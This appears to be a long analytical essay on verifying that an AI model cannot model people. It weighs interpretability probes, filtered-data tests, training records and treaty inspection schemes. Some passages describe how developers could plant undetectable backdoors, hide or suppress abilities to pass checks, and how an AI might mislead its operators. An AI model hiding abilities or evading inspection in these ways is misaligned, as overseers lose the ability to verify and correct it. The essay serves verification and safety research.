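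Patching provides the best evidence for this account. The researchers took a story and question with the answer "coffee", and a second story with new drinks and the answer "tea". They copied the activations at the end of the second prompt into the first. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea", so the activations already contained the word. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which was wrong for both questions. At that stage the activations contained only the mark for "first drink", which in the first story was beer. A model that had only memorised how such stories end would be unlikely to make this mistake.

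Prakash and colleagues found similar results in a smaller model and in one with 405 billion weights, but they used only stories for which the models answered correctly, 80 in each experiment. The account may also be incomplete for longer stories. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models on ten tasks that require matching items, and found that searching by position becomes unreliable for items in the middle of a text, where the models rely more on other cues.

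### A mechanism for minds or for records

The four steps are not specific to minds. Finding the value assigned to a variable earlier in a program requires the same matching. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a small model from scratch on 450,000 artificial programs. The programs had lines such as `b = 8`, `q = b` and `z = q`, and contained no ordinary language or references to people. The model had to find the value of a variable such as `z` by following up to four assignments. It eventually answered more than 99.9% of new programs correctly, using attention heads that pass the value along the chain.

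Even the step that depends on who can see whom may not be specific to minds, since a computer that misses a message also ends up with outdated information. When Sahin and colleagues compared beliefs, photographs and code, they found one group of attention heads that detects an outdated record and another, in later layers, that fetches the answer. They suggest the first group determines whether a lookback fetches the old value or the current one. Adding a signal taken from the photograph task shifted answers about Alice slightly more than adding one from the belief task. The reverse transfer was weaker. On questions about code, the belief signal had only 36% of the effect of the code signal, so the tasks probably don't use entirely the same mechanism.

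Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, used sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red." They found that the model stores both colours in the same kind of "slot", and that a separate "router" selects the believed or the real colour when the question arrives. In a companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), they found that three small models handle paintings, memories and hypothetical situations in much the same way. The part of the network that controlled answers about hypotheticals also largely controlled answers about beliefs. A technical model would need a similar mechanism, because a proof by contradiction starts from a hypothetical and an engineer often has to compare a system's present state with an earlier one.

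If these accounts are right, there may be no separate part of the weights whose absence would confirm claim (b), that a model can't attribute beliefs and goals to others. If an inspector found lookbacks and a router in a technical model, these would be mechanisms the model needs for code and network protocols.

There is some evidence for more specialised parts. *Mechanist* (2026) reports that two families of models develop "belief heads" during pretraining, as they learn to distinguish beliefs from facts. These heads would count as specific to minds only if they mattered much less for outdated photographs or variables than for beliefs.

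Attempts to remove theory of mind have mostly damaged other abilities too:

- Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, studied 20 models. They ablated up to 1% of each model's units, chosen because they responded differently to stories about mental states. Theory of mind scores fell somewhat more than when they ablated unresponsive units, but the models also became worse at keeping track of objects.
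- Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, found that ablating units chosen for their response to hard arithmetic lowered theory of mind scores more than ablating units chosen for their response to false beliefs.
- Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, altered as little as 0.001% of a model's weights, chosen for their effect on theory of mind. The models' scores fell, but they also became worse at repeating a sequence and at understanding language in general. In most of the models, these weights help keep track of word order.

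All this evidence comes from models trained on human text, and the most detailed studies cover only simple beliefs. Wants, intentions and susceptibility to persuasion may depend on more specialised parts of the model. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that units responding to what a speaker intends lay mostly in the last layers, while those responding to false beliefs began in the middle layers. An inspector looking for parts specific to modelling people should probably start with wants and intentions.

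### A genome model that failed one test and passed another

The clearest case of tests giving conflicting results about a filtered model comes from genetics. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi, out of the genome model's training data to make it less useful for designing pathogens. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the model could still predict how mutations affect human viruses.

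They first checked whether the model's output gave harmful mutations lower probabilities than harmless ones. They then trained a linear probe on the model's activations, using 5,600 mutations with known effects, and tested it on 148,505 others. The scores below are correlations between the predicted and measured rankings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Model | Method | Correlation |
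|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 as released | Output | 0.034 |
| Evo 2 after fine-tuning on viruses | Output | 0.164 |
| Evo 2 as released | Probe | 0.159 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, a chatbot | Probe | about 0.104 |

An inspector who looked only at the output would have concluded that the filter had worked. But the probe did about as well as the output of ESM 2, a protein model whose developers had not filtered out these viruses. Fine-tuning Evo 2 for 28.9 hours of chip time raised its output score to roughly the same level but hardly improved the probe's score, which suggests that fine-tuning mainly taught the model to use information its activations already contained.

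In a second test, the researchers trained a probe on 37 influenza strains and used it to predict how deadly 332 others were to mice. The best layer gave a correlation of 0.46. Fine-tuning on related viruses restored the model's ability to predict the DNA of a species it had never seen, in 50 steps and less than an hour of chip time. Fine-tuning worked much less well for more distantly related viruses.

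The probe results are weaker than they first appear. A correlation of 0.159 accounts for only about 2.5% of the variation in the rankings, and Wei and colleagues call the correlations modest. The comparison with ESM 2 also favours the probe, because the probe was trained on 5,600 measured mutations and ESM 2 was not. Llama, which had no training on DNA, reached about two-thirds of Evo 2's score. Much of the probe's success therefore did not depend on knowledge of genomes. A copy of Evo 2 with untrained weights would be a better baseline than Llama, which has a different design.

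The result also doesn't show that forbidden viruses slipped through the filter, because viral proteins obey the same chemistry as other proteins and Evo 2 could have learned something useful about them from permitted DNA. A technical model could similarly learn about its human operators from alarm logs. Without an unfiltered version for comparison, nobody can say how much the filter reduced Evo 2's knowledge of viral proteins.

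Language models can also contain information that their behaviour doesn't show. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) reports that models represent what a speaker intends more reliably than they act on it.

### When the probe does the work

A model computes its activations from the text, so they can't contain information about Alice that the text lacks. A powerful enough probe can therefore compute Alice's belief from the activations even if the model never does.

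Suppose a model uses one number to record where Alice last saw the truck and another to record where it is now, with 0 for Elm Avenue and 1 for Juniper Lane. Her belief is outdated if the two numbers differ. A linear probe can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, so an inspector might conclude that the model doesn't represent outdated beliefs. A slightly more complex probe can classify all four by comparing the numbers, but that comparison happens in the probe and not necessarily in the model.

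Researchers use several controls to find out how much the probe contributes. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks, in which the same probe has to learn random labels:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that does well on random labels is memorising, so its success on the real task is weak evidence about the model. Another control is a classifier that sees only the text. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) describes probes that predicted almost perfectly whether an AI agent would ask its user a question before acting. But on one family of models, a classifier using only simple features of the prompt scored between 0.93 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect.

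The inspector should also train the same probe on an untrained network of the same design, because even layers with random weights combine parts of the input in ways that a probe can exploit. If the probe does just as well there, its success is not evidence that the developer's model learned anything about people. For a technical model, the inspector should also run the probe on the clean control from the retraining tests.

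A probe can pass these controls and still mislead an inspector about how the model works. In the study of the blue and red cups, a probe at the position of the colour word perfectly distinguished believed colours from real ones, and failed on shuffled labels as it should. But when Steele and colleagues altered the slot at that position, answers about belief and reality changed almost equally. The model selects between the believed and real colours elsewhere, in the router.

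Interventions need controls as well. In one of the companion paper's tests, steering in a direction the researchers had calculated by hand changed 48% of answers, but random directions of the same size changed between 16% and 58%. Steele and colleagues also cite a warning that researchers can make any network appear to follow any algorithm if they set no limits on how they match the two.

### Concepts the inspector never thought of

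To train a probe, an inspector must choose a concept and label examples of it. A technical model that learned from control-room logs might represent an operator's alertness as a combination of the time, the number of recent alarms and the delay before each response. Probes for "belief" and "desire" could miss that representation. A negative result therefore applies only to the concepts the inspector chose, in the layers and positions examined, and in a form the probe could read.

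Some methods don't require the inspector to choose concepts in advance. Sparse autoencoders, for example, are small networks that break activations down into many separate features. But someone still has to work out what each feature means. A feature that responds to late-night alarms might represent a tired operator or an overheating pump. The features also never account for the activations completely.

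### Functions that nobody can efficiently find

A dishonest developer could also hide an ability. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that some hidden functions cannot be detected efficiently, assuming certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe. Their proofs concern backdoors, which let anyone with a secret key change a model's answer by slightly altering the input.

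A developer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that an inspector who can only test the model, and doesn't have the key, can't find in any reasonable time an input on which it behaves differently from the original. This has been proved on the assumption that secure digital signatures exist, which much of internet security also assumes. An inspector who has the weights might still notice the part that checks for the key.

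A stronger proof covers inspectors who have both the weights and the training data, but only for certain simple networks with many randomly chosen weights. The developer picks these weights so that they look random but contain a secret pattern. Finding the pattern would require solving a mathematical problem that researchers believe has no efficient solution.

These results rule out any general guarantee that an inspector will find every hidden function. They don't show that a developer could hide, in a large language model, an ability as broad as modeling people. The stronger construction requires the developer to choose the random numbers. Choi and colleagues' method of deriving the starting weights from the training data would remove most of that choice, so a training record could provide protection that inspecting the finished weights can't.

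### Could a formal proof do better?

A formal proof could cover every input of a specified kind. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used a computer to prove safety properties of small networks designed to prevent aircraft collisions. Each network had 300 units that could be on or off, which allows up to 2^300, or about 10^90, combinations. Their method avoided checking most of these, but they also proved that the general problem belongs to a class for which nobody knows an efficient method, and large language models have far more units.

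Understanding how a network works can shorten a proof about its behavior. Jason Gross and colleagues showed this in 2024 with tiny networks, built like language models, that pick the largest of a few numbers. But the parts of the calculation they could not explain weakened the guarantees, and a large model would have many more such parts.

A proof needs a precise statement to prove, and nobody has a mathematical definition of "contains no model of people", so even unlimited computing power would not be enough. An inspector could choose a narrower statement, such as one about how a model responds to records of 20 choices between two options, each followed by a win or a loss. There are 4^20, or about a trillion, such records, and a proof could cover all of them. It would not cover the same choices described in another format, or the model after retraining, which changes the weights. To establish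 claim (d), that nobody could add the ability cheaply, a proof would have to cover every affordable way of training the model further.

### The tools available in 2026

Interpretability researchers are much better at explaining an ability they know a model has than at showing that a model lacks one. Prakash et al. and Sahin et al. started with questions the models could answer, then compared pairs of prompts that differed in one respect. If a technical model can't answer such questions, these methods have no successful behaviour to trace.

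An inspector could still learn something by comparing the developer's model with a clean control, for example by training identical probes on both to predict which warnings operators will miss. If the probe does much better on the developer's model, that model's activations contain information about operators that the agreed corpus doesn't explain. The two models should again be the same size. Steele and colleagues found that three models with about 7 billion weights could reliably infer a character's belief from what the character had seen, while three with about 3 billion could not.

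## What an agreement could require of inspectors

Researchers have published several plans for verifying international agreements about AI. Most aim to stop dangerous training runs, but an agreement restricting human modelling could use many of the same methods.

### What published verification plans offer

Scher and Thiergart come closest to addressing this problem in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). Among dozens of mechanisms, they list an agreement under which countries name the knowledge they don't want models to have and filter it out of the training data. They judge this "moderately easy to do but harder to verify", and suggest that verifiers re-run part of the computation. They warn that an advanced AI may work out the missing knowledge anyway. They also worry that describing dangerous knowledge could help spread it, but a list of forbidden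 subjects such as psychology and fiction would reveal nothing dangerous.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the inspectors' job into four questions:

- Did the developer train and run its models as it declared?
- Do the declared models, data and code follow the rules?
- Did the declared data centres do anything else on a large scale?
- Are there any undeclared data centres?

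A party that wants to cheat will exploit whichever question the inspectors are worst at answering, so the scheme is only about as good as its weakest part.

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of evidence, any one of which, fully built, could in principle answer all four of these questions. Three use equipment: security features inside AI chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The human layers need little preparation, but Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the equipment until researchers make substantial progress.

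Their plan covers only activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. It covers a rule about 90% of a model's training data, but may not cover a rule about all of the data, such as a ban on text about people, because a developer could break that rule with very little computation.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to be led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for those above 10²². Before an approved run, the developer would show inspectors all of its code and data, and an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to consent in writing. The developer would also hand over copies of the model on request, including the final version. Inspectors checking whether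 an AI can model humans would need nearly the same access.

The draft makes exceptions for narrow AI. A technical body could allow larger training runs for uses it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and research on applications such as drug discovery would remain legal. A technical model for designing drugs might well qualify. But the test for permitted research is whether it advances general abilities, and a narrow system can still model people, as a self-driving car does when it predicts what pedestrians and other drivers will do. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, the technical body could also test new models, but the purpose would be to update the limits on training.

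*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogues 28 verification mechanisms. To prevent AI systems that can automate AI research, an agreement might limit code to 5% of a model's training data and cap the model's score on tests of research ability. Negotiators could write a similar rule for text about people, but the limit would have to be far lower, because 5% of a 1-trillion-token corpus is 50 billion tokens, or about 375,000 books. Scher concedes that tests can't yet establish an upper bound on a model's capabilities.

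No test for human modelling appears among Scher's 28 mechanisms, the evaluation methods that Scher and Thiergart list, the example rules that Baker and colleagues give, or the articles of the draft treaty. Negotiators could borrow methods from these plans for getting inspectors to the right weights and data, but they would have to write the test themselves.

### How arms control verifies an absence

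Arms inspectors have more experience of confirming that something isn't there. On 8 March 2023, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) ran a mock inspection at a former military site in Menzingen, Switzerland, to test practical procedures for verifying that a storage site holds no nuclear weapons (Podvig, 2023, *Summary of the Menzingen Verification Experiment*). Countries might need such checks if they agreed to move their warheads from missiles and aircraft into central stores, because each would want to confirm that no warheads remained at other sites.

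*Ceci N'est Pas Une Bombe*, by Lepowsky, Kreutle and colleagues, describes an inspection in which a host team accompanied the inspectors around the site. The inspectors used neutron and gamma measurements to confirm that selected objects were not nuclear. A check like this can show that an object is not nuclear without revealing what it is, which makes the check easier for a host to accept.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the harder task of determining whether a whole country has nuclear material it hasn't declared. In 2024, 137 countries had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol, which gives the agency access to more information and places. The agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of them. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether they had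 any undeclared material.

Inspectors of AI models would need the same distinction, because they could certify a particular set of weights long before they could say the developer had no other version. They would also need a complete inventory to start from. The IAEA reports that it is significantly less able to draw sound conclusions about countries whose older, simplified agreements don't require an initial report on all their nuclear material. The AI equivalent of that report would be a list of every model, every copy and every machine that can run one.

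Inspectors also become less certain of a result as time passes. The IAEA (2025) sets goals for how often its inspectors should check nuclear material, and reported in November 2025 that its check of Iran's highly enriched uranium was overdue. A model's weights can change much faster than a stock of uranium, so a clean result from last month may be very weak evidence about the current weights.

The greatest difference from warhead inspection is that physicists know what radiation a warhead gives off, and inspectors can measure it unless something shields it. Nobody knows of an equivalent signature for the capacity to model humans. The best-understood mechanism for tracking beliefs also tracks outdated copies in computer code, which a technical model is supposed to handle, so finding that mechanism would not show that the model can model humans.

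Nuclear material also leaves traces. The IAEA found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared places in Iran that its inspectors visited in 2019 and 2020. A deleted copy of a model may leave nothing to find. Copying weights also leaves the original intact, so inspectors can't detect a theft by measuring what remains. Most plans track AI chips rather than models because chips, like uranium, are scarce, physical and countable.

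### One scheme, in order

An agreement could put the available kinds of evidence together in six steps.

| Step | Access the inspectors need | Secrets at risk | Failure it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Declare sources | The corpus, the filter, and a list of every model that wrote or rated training data | The developer's choice of data | An unsuitable corpus or a faulty filter |
| 2. Attest the run | A recorder on the training machines, plus selected batches and checkpoints | Training code and methods | Undeclared data, or starting weights that already contained human models |
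| 3. Test behaviour | The ability to run the final weights on any input | Mainly the inspectors' own questions | Abilities that the model shows when asked |
| 4. Retrain under supervision | A copy of the weights that inspectors can alter, plus control models | The weights themselves | Abilities that the developer hid, or that anyone could restore cheaply |
| 5. Inspect internals | The weights and activations | The model's design | Information about people that doesn't appear in the output |
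| 6. Monitor later changes | Logs, staff, and the data centre at short notice | How the developer uses the model | Retraining after the inspection, and secret copies |

The order of these steps matters because the recorder has to run during training. When training ends, the developer should publish a hash of the final weights. Inspectors can then use the hash to confirm that the model they test is the one in the record. They can draw their questions from the agreed pool only after this check.

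For the first step, Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to check data without reading all of it. Inspectors can trace random documents back to their origin, compare token frequencies with what is normal for that kind of text, or measure how well an existing model predicts each document. A model trained only on approved engineering papers should predict a short story badly, so human readers could start with the documents it predicted worst. A developer could still disguise forbidden text. Baker and colleagues suggest storing a developer's programs securely until better methods for checking them exist, and inspectors could do the same with the data. A developer who cheated could then be caught by future methods as well as present ones.

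The second step needs a recorder like the one in *Training Witnesses*, and the inspectors should replay some of the recorded steps on machines that the developer doesn't control. Baker and colleagues describe a "trusted cluster" for this, a small group of computers that the inspectors supply and operate. The developer supervises their use and controls what information leaves the room, which could be as little as "pass" or "fail". That protects the developer's secrets but leaves an honest developer with no way to contest a mistake, so the agreement would have to let the developer's staff examine the full result inside the room.

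The third and fifth steps could also take place there. Another option is Confidential Computing, a feature of some AI chips that lets two parties run a program they have both approved on their combined secret data. This would hide the questions from the developer and the weights from the inspectors. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that secure versions of either arrangement were one to six years away. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current chips would withstand attacks by a determined government, citing a graduate student who used a laptop to break one of Intel's security modules in 2020.

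If the fourth step, retraining, succeeds, the inspectors will have made a capable technical model that can also model people, which the agreement forbids. They should therefore retrain only in the trusted cluster, and both sides should watch them erase the result.

A minimum recovery cost would also mainly deter thieves and small groups. Scher and Thiergart point out that research on making models hard to fine-tune mostly considers attackers with less than 1% of the computing power used in the original training. A government might be willing to use more than 100% if it could do so secretly, and with that much it could train a new model on anything it liked.

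The fifth step, inspecting the internals, is the least developed, and its results shouldn't decide a case alone. Inspectors can use them to decide where to look. If the comparison with the clean control suggests that the model has extra information about operators, the inspectors could return to the third step with new questions about those operators.

### The gap after the inspection

The sixth step is probably the weakest part of the scheme. The draft treaty would let anyone train a model with fewer than 10²² operations without approval, and keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings. By the draft's estimate, those chips could perform 10²² operations in about a week. Restoring the missing knowledge to the largest filtered protein model took at most 24 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly one four-hundredth as many, so the same chips would need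 about 25 minutes.

Nobody knows whether a technical model would need more retraining than that to model people. If it needed a similar amount, counting chips would not prevent the retraining, and inspectors would have to guard the weights instead. Scher and Thiergart suggest confining a model to the data centre where it was trained, or to a few others, with security strong enough to stop the host country's staff from copying the weights. Inspectors could then compare the running weights with the certified hash as often as they liked. The developer would need a new inspection after any update.

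Whistleblowers could report activity that the logs don't record. Scher cites as a model the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties the Commission collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. However, Baker and colleagues expect evidence from people to be unreliable for small projects, because few people need to know about them. Retraining a stolen copy of a model could be one such project, since two engineers and a rack of chips would be enough.

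The draft treaty also provides for challenge inspections, in which one country can demand a check of another's facility at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its members this right, and the inspected country cannot refuse, but Scher notes that no member has ever used it.

### What three clean checks would establish

In the earlier example, where 10% of models violate the agreement and a check catches 60% of them with 1% false alarms, one clean result leaves a 4.3% chance of violation. If inspectors run three such checks and their errors are independent, each clean result multiplies the odds of violation by 0.40/0.99:

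odds after three clean results = (0.10/0.90) × (0.40/0.99)³ ≈ 0.0073

That is a probability of about 0.7%. For 1,000 models, the possible results are:

| Flags from three independent checks | Violators (of 100) | Compliant models (of 900) | Chance of violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | 873.3 | 0.7% |
| One | 28.8 | 26.5 | 52% |
| Two or three | 64.8 | 0.3 | 99.6% |

A developer flagged once is about as likely to be honest as to be cheating, so an agreement that punished every flag would punish many honest developers. Baker and colleagues suggest milder responses to ambiguous findings. Inspectors could first ask for an explanation, then investigate the specific finding, then demand more intrusive checks or a temporary pause.

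The 0.7% figure assumes that the checks fail for unrelated reasons. If all three miss the same violators, 40 of the 100 still pass, and the chance of violation after three clean results stays near 4.3%. The real figure is probably between these two. For example, if 20 of the 100 violators know a trick that defeats every check, and each check independently catches 75% of the other 80, each check still catches 60% of violators overall, but the chance of violation after three clean results is 2.4%. A fourth check of the same quality would lower it only to 2.3%.

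Behavioural tests, retraining and probes could easily share a weakness because all three examine the finished weights. A developer who trained a model on novels and then suppressed what it had learned might get past all three. A training record would fail for other reasons, such as a flaw in the recorder. An agreement would probably gain more from pairing a training record with one good test of the weights than from adding a third test of the weights.

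Inspectors could measure how often the checks miss the same model. They would ask a separate team to build models that break the rules in different ways, then run every check on each one. Out of 20 such models, about one should pass all three checks if the checks' errors are independent, compared with eight if the checks always fail together. Each model would need its own training run, so inspectors would probably have to use small ones.

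The calculation also assumes that the violation is in the weights the inspectors receive. If half of the violators submit a clean model and secretly use another, no test of the submitted model will expose them. Three clean results from otherwise independent checks would then leave a 5.6% chance of violation, higher than the chance left by one clean result when every violator submits its real model.

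A developer could produce the first real detection rates without waiting for a treaty. *Projects on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* lists a 2025 UNIDIR report in which Tamara Patton and Pavel Podvig propose "demonstrative verification". A state that wants to show it has kept its obligations sets out a detailed protocol, uses open data to prove its compliance and may invite independent observers. A laboratory with a modest technical model and no trade secrets in its corpus could do the same.

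### Restricting uses instead of weights

Governments that found all this too uncertain could restrict how people use AI instead of what its weights contain. They could ban companion chatbots, forbid the use of AI to profile or persuade individuals, and require certain engineering projects to use only approved models. Scher considers a similar list of approved models for monitored chips. He thinks it makes more sense to list the models people may run than the ones they may not, because nobody can easily rule out that a model has a dangerous ability.

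For private systems, Scher and Thiergart propose a filter that checks all of a model's inputs and outputs and reports only whether they are permitted. They estimate that it would add less than 10% to the cost of running the model. A filter can detect a subject more easily than a purpose, so a ban on all discussion of cybersecurity would be easier to enforce than a ban on planning cyberattacks. Similarly, a filter could block questions about a named person's motives far more reliably than manipulation.

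Such a filter can miss many forbidden exchanges and still be useful, because a serious violation usually takes many exchanges and detecting one is enough to prove it. Even a filter with an independent 1% chance of catching each forbidden exchange would probably expose a user who made several hundred. But a user who found a disguise that the filter never recognised could use it indefinitely.

Under rules on use, one conversation with a public product can be enough for a regulator to prove a breach, as the Pennsylvania case showed. Developers could also keep their general models, so they would have much less reason to refuse such rules. Many AI companies already run filters against prohibited uses, although Scher expects them to find it much harder to prove to outsiders that a filter covers everything.

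Hidden uses are the main difficulty. Baker and colleagues note that checks on public products would miss a private disinformation operation, and that a dishonest company might recognise the inspectors' questions and fake the answers. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to verify that nobody is training a new AI than to verify that an existing one isn't doing something dangerous.

A rule on use also does little about the worry behind the audit argument. If an engineer asks a general model for a bridge design and gets a convincing but flawed one, the rule permits both the request and the answer, so the filter flags neither. Only a rule on weights addresses that danger. It also limits what a thief could do with a stolen copy, at least until someone restores the model's capacity to model humans.

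Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, observes a similar tension in deciding when to relax limits on AI, where a condition that everyone can verify tends to measure the risk less accurately. Governments worried mainly about companies using AI to influence the public could reasonably choose the rule on use, because inspectors can look for the harm where it occurs. Governments worried that an AI might mislead its own operators would need the rule on weights, even though they could verify it less well.
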